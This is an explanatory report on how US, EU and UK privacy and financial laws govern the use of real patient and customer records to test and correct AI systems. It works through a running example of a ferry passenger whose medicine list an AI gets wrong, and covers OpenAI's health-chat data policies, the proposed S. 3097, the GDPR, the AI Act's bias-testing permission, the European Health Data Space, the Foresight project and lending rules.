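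Imagined patients also have no outcomes, so a rubric can only be used to compare an answer with what physicians or guidelines recommend. The researchers who exposed the weak sepsis predictor could compare its warnings with what happened to real patients. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, examined 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in an authoritative guideline, and 28 contradicted the guideline they referred to. By this measure the rubrics are mostly sound, but following a guideline can itself be a mistake, as it often was in the NHS medication study. A rubric catches such errors only if its author thought to include the patient's circumstances.

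### What OpenAI can see and outsiders cannot

OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week and that millions of clinicians use it weekly. It also says that physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses reflecting this use, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics. OpenAI can therefore base its tests on the questions people ask, while outside evaluators have to guess those questions or collect their own. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) collected its own on a small scale, with physicians comparing 11 models in real-world settings.

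OpenAI can also find much rarer errors. InclusionMed's team had each model answer the 525 tasks eight times, which gave 4,200 answers per model. Even if those tasks resembled everyday use, an error that occurs once in a million answers would have about a 0.4% chance of appearing among them, whereas it would appear about a thousand times in a billion answers. OpenAI runs what it calls "privacy-preserving monitors" on billions of health messages a week. It reported in June 2026 that the share of responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

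Outsiders cannot check that figure. OpenAI's announcement does not give the rates before and after, so a 71% fall could be from 10 in 1,000 responses to about 3, or from 10 in a million to about 3. It also does not give the share of errors that the monitors miss. Like the rubrics, the monitors are limited to the conversation. If a doctor types an incomplete list of a patient's medicines, the answer may look correct and still be dangerous, and OpenAI would need the patient's record to find out.

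However, outsiders can examine HealthBench itself because OpenAI published it. They found the contradictory screening rubric, measured the physicians' disagreement and compared the newer benchmark's criteria with guidelines. They cannot examine MedHELM's 14 private datasets, which contain the kind of hospital records that HealthBench lacks.

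## Consumer health chats and the proposed Health Information Privacy Reform Act

On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began letting people in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT, giving it context that a typed question leaves out. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

Suppose the ferry passenger gets home, connects his hospital record to ChatGPT and asks which tablets to take. ChatGPT goes by the list of current medicines and leaves out warfarin. His daughter phones the ward and learns that he should restart it the next day, so he gives the answer a thumbs-down. OpenAI then has the record, the wrong answer and feedback that something was wrong with it. The hospital would have had to de-identify the record or get the man's authorization before sending it to OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, but he can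 share it himself in a few minutes.

### Who regulates a health chat

HIPAA does not protect information that a patient gives to an ordinary consumer app. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu, gives the example of a prescription list. HIPAA protects the list at the pharmacy but not in the app where the patient looks for a discount coupon. The same applies to a lab result that someone pastes into a consumer chatbot. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, has said that sharing records with ChatGPT "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records", though the hospital's own copy stays protected. OpenAI sells versions of ChatGPT that hospitals can use under HIPAA, but the consumer health feature is not one of them, according to the email security company Paubox.

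The main federal regulator for consumer apps is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against a company that breaks its promises. In 2023 it fined GoodRx, which runs a prescription discount app, $1.5 million for sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to. The FTC also requires companies to notify people after a breach of their personal health records. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) notes that these records can include information collected to train, validate or use medical AI. Neither power stops a company from training on health chats if it has told users it does.

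State law may stop OpenAI from training its next model on the man's chat. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a service needs, and people can sue under it (Budhraja, 2026, *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*). Fixing a fault in the feature he is using arguably counts as something the service needs, but training a new model probably does not, so a user in Washington would have to consent to it first. Nevada also has a consumer health privacy law. New York's legislature has passed one, and the ACLU's *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* urges Governor Hochul to sign it.

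### What OpenAI does with health chats

OpenAI has changed its policy on training. When the health feature was a separate space within ChatGPT, OpenAI stated on a help page that it did not train its foundation models, the general models behind its products, on health conversations, files or memories, which are details that ChatGPT carries over from one chat to the next. In its current privacy notice, OpenAI tells users to choose whether their conversations and memories train those models. Paubox reports that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from connected medical records. But an answer about the man's tablets would repeat part of his record, so a conversation that OpenAI trains on could still contain that part.

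No federal statute required OpenAI to adopt either policy. The older policy barred it from training on the missing-warfarin case even if the man wanted it to, while the current one allows it if his settings do. How many such cases OpenAI gets probably depends heavily on the default setting, just as consent rates in medical research depend on whether patients must opt in or opt out.

Unlike a single hospital, OpenAI can lose most of its cases and still have plenty to learn from. If 300 million people each ask one question a week, and one answer in 10 million contains a particular dangerous error, about 30 people a week will receive it. If only a tenth of users allow training, OpenAI can still learn from about three of those cases a week. However, people with HIV or a history of addiction have more to lose from a leak and may be more likely to refuse, so OpenAI may get fewer corrections for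 answers to such patients.

Turning off training does not necessarily keep OpenAI's staff from reading a chat. OpenAI's general rules for consumer services let authorised staff see content on a "need-to-know basis", and the company logs each access. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used", although it also invites people to connect their medical records.

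Users can delete health conversations at any time. When OpenAI first launched the feature in January 2026, it said that users could have chats deleted from its systems within 30 days. If the man deletes his chat, OpenAI should therefore lose the failure case within about a month.

The effect of the thumbs-down is less clear. In 2025, OpenAI's general rule for ChatGPT was that rating an answer allowed the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. If OpenAI applies that rule to health chats, the man's thumbs-down could let the company train on part of his medical record. If it does not, and he has turned training off, OpenAI learns that he disliked the answer but cannot train on the conversation that shows why.

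Anthropic's stated policy of not training its models on users' health data is stricter. If Claude made the same mistake about the man's tablets, Anthropic would need an invented case or a paid clinician to correct it through training. Anthropic also describes its Claude for Healthcare product as "HIPAA-ready". The term means that a hospital can use the product in compliance with HIPAA, but it does not make HIPAA apply when a consumer uploads a record.

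Companies also lose feedback when people do not trust them enough to use a health feature. In *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI*, Vaidya (2026) reported on a survey in which Americans said they were increasingly concerned about their health data. A company that promises not to train on health chats may therefore get more conversations to check for errors, but it can't use them as training examples. Outsiders can't tell whether the gain in conversations outweighs the loss of training examples.

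### The November 2026 HIPAA rule

A new HIPAA rule will probably lead patients to move more records into apps. HHS published the rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Under HIPAA's general timetable, organisations would have 180 days from the effective date to comply, until July 18, 2027, unless the rule sets another date.

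The rule halves the time providers have to give patients their records. It also sets terms for sharing records with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). HHS said it changed the standards because the old ones could discourage patients from getting their records and make it harder for providers to coordinate care. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing.

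Two advocates of patient access, Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, welcomed the rule in Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). They also asked for simpler identity checks and for records that AI can use. Valdes has a commercial interest because she runs b.well, which supplies data infrastructure for consumer health AI products.

Each transfer of a health record to an app creates a second copy, which HIPAA does not cover. Companies that run health chatbots will therefore have more real records to use in finding their models' errors. Academic researchers and the hospital that supplied the record will not normally see those errors. For example, if ChatGPT leaves out a patient's warfarin, the hospital will learn of it only if the patient or a family member reports it.

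### What S. 3097 would do

A bill in the US Senate would put legal limits on the copies that apps hold. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) in November 2025. The committee approved a rewritten version 22–0 on July 30, 2026. Cassidy reported it to the full Senate on August 4, according to the U.S. Senate's official record of the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026).

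The bill covers identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, even if no doctor, hospital or insurer ever held it. HHS would have 18 months after enactment to consult the FTC and write privacy and security rules for this information. The table applies the bill, but not state law, to the ferry passenger's failure case.

| Use of the failure case | Hospital's copy under HIPAA | OpenAI's copy today | OpenAI's copy under S. 3097 |
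| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a product for all customers | Usually needs authorization or de-identification | Depends on the user's settings | Depends on the rules HHS writes |
| Keeping it as a permanent test | Vendor must return or destroy it when the contract ends, if feasible | Possible until the user deletes the chat | Only while reasonably necessary, with exceptions |
| De-identifying it | Safe Harbor or expert determination | OpenAI chooses the method | At least expert determination |
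| Giving it to a government agency | Allowed for some purposes, such as health oversight | OpenAI's policy | Only under legal compulsion |

The bill's AI clause concerns the minimum necessary standard. HHS would have a year to issue regulations on how the standard applies to information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model, according to the official text that Budhraja quotes. HHS would also have to review the regulations at least every three years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). The bill as introduced, summarised in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, provided only for non-binding guidance. The clause covers PHI as well as consumer data, so Liu is wrong that the bill would change nothing for hospitals.

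Rerunning the man's question on a new model would presumably count as validating the model, and correcting the fault as modifying it. HHS would have to decide how much of his record those tasks require. If it allowed testers to see only the medicines list, they would miss the omission, because the answer would match the list and the restart date is in the cardiologist's note. If it allowed them to see whatever they need to explain an error, the regulations could reassure hospitals whose lawyers now hesitate.

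The word "operate" could matter even more, because it covers what a model reads while answering a patient. The hospital's AI left out the warfarin because it read too little of the record. A strict limit on what models may read would cause more errors like this.

The retention clause would bar a company from keeping health information longer than is reasonably necessary. The exceptions include completing a transaction the user requested, complying with the law, preventing fraud, and conducting research under an ethics board. OpenAI collected the man's record to answer his question, which took seconds. It could argue that checking later models for the same mistake is part of providing a safe service, but that argument becomes harder to defend the longer it keeps the record.

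The bill would also let users have their data deleted within 30 days of asking. If people deleted 2% of the stored conversations each month, a collection of 6,000 would shrink over two years to

6,000 × 0.98^24 ≈ 3,700

The chance that it contained at least one example of a 1-in-2,000 error would fall from 95% to 84%. OpenAI already lets users delete chats, so the bill would mainly make deletion a legal right.

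The research exception could let OpenAI keep the case for longer. OpenAI could ask an ethics board to approve a study of how often ChatGPT omits paused drugs, using stored conversations. The exception is less likely to cover conversations kept only to train the next model, since product training fits poorly with the usual definition of research. A company that wanted to keep a lasting collection of failures would therefore have a reason to write a study protocol and submit it to an ethics board.

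De-identifying the case is another option, and the bill's stricter standard might suit it. An expert could remove the ferry accident but keep the dates, which Safe Harbor would remove, if the remaining risk of re-identification was very small. The bill would also forbid anyone to re-identify the data, with civil penalties for violations. OpenAI could spread the expert's fee over millions of conversations, but a small app company with 20 failure cases might find it cheaper to delete them.

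The bill would make identifiable cases harder to share. It requires the user's revocable written authorization for any sale, licence or transfer of health information, so an outside red-teamer might need the man's signature to study his conversation. It also bars companies from giving health information to a government body "except as compelled by warrant, subpoena, court order, or other compulsory process". This protects people from having their health data passed to the police, for instance. Read literally, it would also prevent OpenAI from voluntarily sending an identifiable failure case to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, or to a government team that tests AI models.

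The bill excludes information that some other laws already cover, including the laws on financial privacy and patient safety work product. If the hospital reports to a Patient Safety Organization that its AI omitted warfarin, the bill's limits would not apply to the report. OpenAI cannot easily report ChatGPT's mistake through the same confidential channel, because the channel exists for health providers. A bank whose chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a medical bill would generally remain under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

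The committee also removed the introduced bill's requirement that companies whose products generate wellness data, such as step counts, tell users in plain language that HIPAA did not protect the data and let them opt out. Budhraja, whose article appeared on the blog of a health data company, notes that this was the only duty on health apps that could have taken effect before HHS wrote rules.

### Supporters, likely opponents and the bill's prospects

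Cassidy argues that smartwatches and health apps raise privacy concerns "that didn’t exist when it was just a patient and a doctor" (The HIPAA Journal, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act Advanced by HELP Committee*, 2026). His Democratic co-sponsor, Maggie Hassan, says that people deserve to know who has their health information and how companies use it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, says that the bill closes a long-standing gap by extending protections like HIPAA's to data from apps and wearable devices.

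No committee member spoke against the bill, but Alston & Bird expect that digital health companies, advertising technology firms and app developers may resist it. Companies that make money from health data would need written permission to sell it or use it for marketing, and would have to delete data that they now keep. They would also have to follow stricter state laws, which the bill leaves in force. A separate proposal from June 2026 would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). A ban on sales alone would not prevent a company from testing its own models on its users' chats.

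Liu supports the aim of protecting this data but doubts that the agencies will write rules that achieve it. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an HHS rule that gave extra protection to reproductive health records, about a year after HHS issued it. S. 3097 would give HHS clearer authority than it had for that rule, but Liu still expects an agency that fears lawsuits to write narrow rules and borrow heavily from HIPAA. Those rules could give a step count the same default protection as a fertility log, and could carry over HIPAA's uncertainty about whether improving a product counts as research, operations or neither.

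The bill has passed neither chamber. IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists the latest action as the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on August 4. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member of Congress would have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law this month, HHS would have until December 2027 to issue the AI regulations and until June 2028 to issue the main privacy rules.

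## European rules on testing with health data

In the European Union, the GDPR applies to a medical record whether a hospital, a vendor or a chatbot company holds it. Article 9 bans processing health data but lists ten exceptions, four of which could cover a test of a hospital's AI.

| Exception in Article 9(2) | How a tester could use it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Explicit consent | The man lets the vendor keep his case as a test | He can withdraw his consent at any time |
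| (h) Providing care and managing health services | The hospital studies why its AI omitted the warfarin | Someone bound by professional secrecy must be responsible for the work |
| (i) Public health, including the quality and safety of care and medical devices | A manufacturer investigates a fault in a device already in use | Needs a basis in EU or national law |
| (j) Scientific research | A university measures how often AI summaries omit paused drugs | Needs a basis in EU or national law, and safeguards for patients |

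The tester must also respect purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the patient. A hospital that reruns its own AI on the man's record to stop it omitting drugs can easily argue that the purposes are compatible, but a vendor that wants the record to improve a product it sells in ten countries will find this much harder.

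The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which data were collected, and lets researchers keep the data for longer, if they protect the data, for instance by pseudonymising them. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, count technological development and privately funded work as research, so a company testing its own product may well qualify. But because national research laws differ, a team that tests one system in the Netherlands and France may need two legal opinions.

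### Coded records after EDPS v SRB

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Data are anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers to remove.

Pseudonymised data are personal data for whoever holds the key to the codes. On September 4, 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on whether they are also personal data for a recipient without the key. The case arose after Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017 and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB collected their comments, replaced the names with codes that only it could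 reverse, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that it was sharing their comments.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) picks out three holdings, each of which affects medical testing:

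- A person's opinion is personal data about that person. A doctor's rating or correction of an AI summary is therefore probably personal data about the doctor, even after the hospital has removed everything about the patient.
- Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person.
- The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects their data. A hospital that plans to send coded records to a vendor must mention this to patients at the start, even if the vendor could never identify them.

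Suppose the Rotterdam hospital replaces the ferry passenger's name with a code and sends the failure case to its vendor. The cardiologist's note still mentions the ferry accident, so an engineer could find the man through the local news. The GDPR therefore applies to the vendor's copy. If the hospital first removes the mention of the accident, the vendor may hold no personal data and could use the case to improve its product for everyone. The hospital still holds personal data, because it has the key to the code, and it needs an exception under Article 9 to share the case.

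The court was interpreting the regulation that governs EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines both terms identically. The ruling helps vendors but gives them less certainty than a list of identifiers would. A vendor has to judge what it could reasonably find out, and that judgment may change when it buys another dataset or hires a company that already knows the patients.

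### Testing for bias under the AI Act

To find out whether a system works worse for one ethnic group, a tester has to know the patients' ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects in the same way as their health data. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analyses this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

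The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) on July 27, 2026, six days before it was due to apply, and put a broader version in a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers hospitals and others that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They can already rely on it because that part of the Act is in force. Most duties for high-risk systems will start on December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028, for certain regulated products, including many medical devices.

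Suppose a company sells a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and doctors suspect that it misses heart attacks more often in patients of South Asian origin.

| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for the heart attack test |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work well enough | The company must show why it needs real patients' records |
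| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and staff cannot copy the ethnicity field into other projects |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Only named analysts with a duty of confidentiality open the records, and the company logs each access |
| (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them | The company may not send the records to an outside auditor |
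| (e) Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The company cannot rerun the test on next year's version with the same records |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The company adds these to the records of processing that the GDPR already requires |

The company could start with invented patients, changing only the ethnicity, as the clinicians in the Stanford exercise did. That would show whether ethnicity alone changes the system's output, but it would not reveal faults that arise because some patients describe chest pain differently or because notes taken through an interpreter are shorter. Anonymised records might not help either, since the details the system needs could identify people in a small group. The company can therefore probably meet condition (a), but it has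 to make the argument in writing.

The number of patients is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the system misses 10% of heart attacks in South Asian patients and 5% in everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many heart attacks in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year, 4% of them in South Asian patients, sees 20 such cases a year and would need almost 22 years to collect enough. The company could instead collect one year's records from 22 such hospitals. Article 4a would let it analyse the records, but each hospital would need its own legal ground for handing them over. If the hospitals relied on Article 4a to run the test themselves, condition (d) would stop them from pooling their records, but each could still test separately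 and share only the counts.

Condition (e) also makes it hard to check that a bias stays fixed. The bias could return in a later version of the system, after the company has deleted the records that revealed it.

### Testing for other faults

Article 4a does not cover general red-teaming. The AI that left out the ferry passenger's warfarin would leave out any patient's paused drug, so this is an error but not a bias. A tester who wants to find such errors in real records has to rely on the GDPR's exceptions. The 2026 regulation mentions red-teaming only as a way to check whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material.

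Article 59 is the AI Act's one other provision that loosens data protection law, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose in a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that a national authority supervises. The system must serve an important public interest, which can include diagnosis and treatment. As with bias testing, the developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements, must be unable to use synthetic or anonymised data instead, and must delete the personal data afterwards. Each member state must have a sandbox running, alone or with other states, by August 2, 2027. A sandbox could suit a vendor that wants to red-team one product before launch, but not one that wants to keep a permanent collection of failure cases.

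### The unfinished half of the Digital Omnibus

Article 4a came from the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed on the package's AI half on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. In January, data protection authorities had asked that bias testing with sensitive data stay limited to what is strictly necessary, National Law Review reports, and the final text includes that limit.

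The half that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to add to the definition of personal data that the same information can be personal for one organisation and not for another. This resembles the court's ruling in EDPS v SRB, but critics thought the proposal went further. The European dentists' association CED (2026) warned that a company unable to identify the patients in its data could then "analyze it, sell it, or use it to train AI" without following the rules on sensitive data. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would considerably narrow the concept of personal data.

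The Council of the EU announced its position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. A note from the Council's presidency puts these standards in a new Article 29a. They could help hospitals more than a new definition would, if they specify what a hospital has to remove before it sends a failure case to a vendor.

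ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two changes that the Commission also proposed specifically for AI. One would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" as a lawful basis for building and running AI systems, though they would still need an exception under Article 9 to use health data. The other would add such an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, it would apply where removing the data is not feasible. This exception would help a chatbot company whose web data happen to include people's illnesses, but it fits poorly with a test that someone deliberately builds from hospital records.

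The Council and Parliament cannot negotiate a final text until Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that talks within Parliament were on hold in early December 2026 because of divisions in the EPP, its largest group. Until the two institutions agree on a final text, the GDPR and the ruling in EDPS v SRB apply as they stand.

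### A request under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will let evaluators test on real records without persuading each hospital to share them. It became law in March 2025, but its main rules on secondary use do not apply until March 26, 2029. The rules for genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other types follow on March 26, 2031.

Each member state must set up a health data access body, which decides who may use the data and for what. Article 53 of the regulation lists the permitted purposes. One of them is health research that aims to benefit patients or professionals, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. The regulation forbids some other uses, such as advertising or setting a person's insurance premium. If the body grants a permit, hospitals have to supply the data.

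Suppose that in April 2029 a university team wants to know how often AI discharge summaries omit paused drugs. It expects about one omission in 2,000 discharges, so it wants a sample of at least 6,000.

1. The team finds suitable hospitals in a public catalogue and applies to the access body. It explains its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. Access bodies provide anonymised data unless the applicant shows that these would not do, so the team explains that it needs typed notes with exact dates, which are hard to anonymise. One application can cover hospitals in several countries.
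2. The body has three months to decide and can take three more.
3. The hospitals have three months to deliver the records, and the body can give them up to three more.
4. The body normally has two months to put the pseudonymised records into a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that only people named in the permit can enter.
5. The team runs the AI system there and takes out only results that contain no personal data.

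Getting the data takes eight months if everyone uses the normal time limits, and 14 months with both extensions. Developers may release a new model in the meantime, so the team should choose which version to test after the data arrives.

The team also has to get the AI system into the secure environment. This is easy with an open model, but a commercial model that runs only on its provider's servers requires either the provider's cooperation or a secure environment in a cloud that offers the model. The failure cases have to stay inside the environment, so the team can publish the omission rate but not the notes that explain it. The permit could name some of the vendor's engineers so that they could read the cases there, much as a provider's engineers can apply for access to MIMIC.

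A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more. The team could rerun the same test on every new version for a decade, which neither Article 4a nor a typical HIPAA contract with a vendor allows. The data must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, but the body can keep the instructions for rebuilding the dataset.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so it does not remove cases from a test already running. If as few people opt out as in the vaccination study, the team will lose very little data, but it could lose more if patients learn about the system from a scandal. For some important purposes, member states may let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out, but a company testing its product could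 not use this exception.

### Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London have already tried to build a medical AI on the records of England's entire population. They trained the model, Foresight, on de-identified data from about 57 million people. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes it as a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reported in *The Observer* article *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The UK is outside the European Health Data Space, but its version of the GDPR has the same basic rules on research and on the purposes for which data can be used.

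The data included family doctors' records that NHS England, which runs the health service, had collected for research on COVID-19. A joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not heard about the training beforehand. In May 2025 the committee wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" and questioned whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. NHS England then paused the project.

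The doctors mainly objected to how the data might be used. Family doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)). The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. It also complained that the researchers had not put the project to an advisory group of doctors first, according to ICT&health's *Foresight revolutionaire AI of privacy debacle*. Ball also reports a worry that records without names and addresses can still contain enough detail to identify people.

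The researchers replied that pandemic policy exemptions covered Foresight because they were using it only for studies related to COVID-19. They had also kept the model and all the data inside NHS England's secure environment, under what King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs* calls "strict NHS control". An earlier version had used records from only two NHS trusts. With records from the whole population, they hoped to make predictions that also worked for minority groups and people with rare diseases, who are often missing from smaller datasets. The heart attack example supports this reasoning, since even a large hospital sees too few patients from a small group to measure how well a system works for them.

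The secure environment addresses the worry about identification well, though a model trained on real records can memorise some of them, as the Yale experiment showed. It does not address the objection about purpose. NHS England says that Foresight would help to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", which links it to the original data collection. But a model that forecasts all kinds of future illness goes well beyond what most doctors would understand by COVID-19 research. The doctors have the stronger case on consultation. It is less clear who is right about the law, and NHS England's decision to pause does not settle that question.

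Under the European Health Data Space, an access body would have examined the purpose before anyone trained the model, and patients could have opted out. Doctors would have had less say than they did in England, because the regulation obliges most holders of health data to supply the data once the body has granted a permit. Very small organisations, which could include many family practices, are exempt unless national law removes the exemption.

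In July 2026, more than a year after the pause, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as "currently paused". Until it resumes, the researchers cannot use those 57 million records to find out which patients the model makes wrong predictions for.

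## Financial records: lending data and suspicious activity reports

Banks use AI to answer customers, decide who gets credit and detect money laundering. They need real cases to find these systems' mistakes, and some involve medical bills. Suppose the ferry passenger's hospital charges his card $1,800 twice for the same bill. He asks his bank's chatbot, which a vendor supplies, to dispute the second charge. The chatbot treats the two payments as instalments and tells him that nothing is wrong. The failure case consists of his question, the card payments and the wrong answer.

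The hospital's copy of the bill is PHI, while the bank's record of the payments is covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The Act protects "nonpublic personal information", which eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011) defines to include card purchases and even the fact that someone is a customer. The Act covers only personal and household finance, so it would not protect a clinic's own conversations with its bank.

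### Whether the chatbot vendor may keep the conversation

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the Act's privacy rules for most lenders, allows several exceptions to customers' right to opt out of data sharing. A bank may share what a company needs to service accounts or process transactions. CFPB's *§ 1016.14 Exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* extends this to billing, insurance claims and utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether treatment was necessary. *§ 1016.15 Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* covers fraud prevention, risk control and customer disputes. For other services, *§ 1016.13 Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing* requires the bank's contract to forbid the vendor from using the information for anything else.

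A vendor that receives the conversation under an exception for servicing accounts or resolving disputes may use it only for that activity, according to CFPB's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information*. The vendor may therefore use it to correct this bank's chatbot, but probably not to train a product for other banks. So far the result is much the same as under HIPAA.

However, the bank can also share the conversation outside the exceptions if it has given the man notice and he has not opted out. The rule then limits whom the vendor may pass the conversation to, but not how the vendor uses it. HIPAA has no comparable opt-out provision for product training. If customers opted out as rarely as parents did in the vaccination study, the vendor could keep almost every conversation.

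The vendor can also remove the identifiers, because the rule does not protect "blind data", which contains no personal identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. This list is much shorter than HIPAA's 18 identifiers, and it would let the vendor keep the dates of the two payments. But the remaining information must not identify the customer, so if the man typed that the bill was for the ferry accident, the vendor should delete that too.

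| How the vendor receives the conversation | Correcting this bank's chatbot | Training a product for all banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under an exception for services or disputes | Allowed | Probably not allowed |
| With the customer's consent | Allowed if he agreed to it | Allowed if he agreed to it |
| After notice, if he did not opt out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Without anything that identifies him | Allowed | Allowed |

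Vendors of fraud detection software have a better argument for pooling cases. The exception for preventing "actual or potential fraud" does not specify whose fraud, so a vendor could argue that training one detector for ten banks is the same activity for which each bank supplied its data. A bank can still forbid this in its contract.

These rules help less with AI that decides insurance claims. The CFPB's regulation excludes the insurance activities of companies that state insurance regulators supervise, and it leaves HIPAA's standards unchanged. A developer investigating why a model rejected a claim for the ferry passenger's hospital stay therefore mainly has to satisfy HIPAA.

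### Testing for racial bias without asking about race

Lenders often lack the information they need to test for discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* sets out the exceptions. The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but also makes it harder to notice that a model rejects more Black applicants, for example because of where they live. The EU's new permission to use sensitive data for bias testing is broader than the exceptions available to US lenders.

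Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders must request the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants for most home loans, so that regulators can check for discrimination. A bank can therefore compare its mortgage model's decisions with what applicants reported, but it cannot do the same for its credit card model.

For other loans, a lender may ask about race as part of a self-test, a voluntary check of whether it complies with the Act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. Applicants who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the sample could leave out the people the test is meant to protect.

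The lender can also infer race from surnames and addresses. In a common method, it starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / [sum of the same product over all groups]

The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is

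(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67

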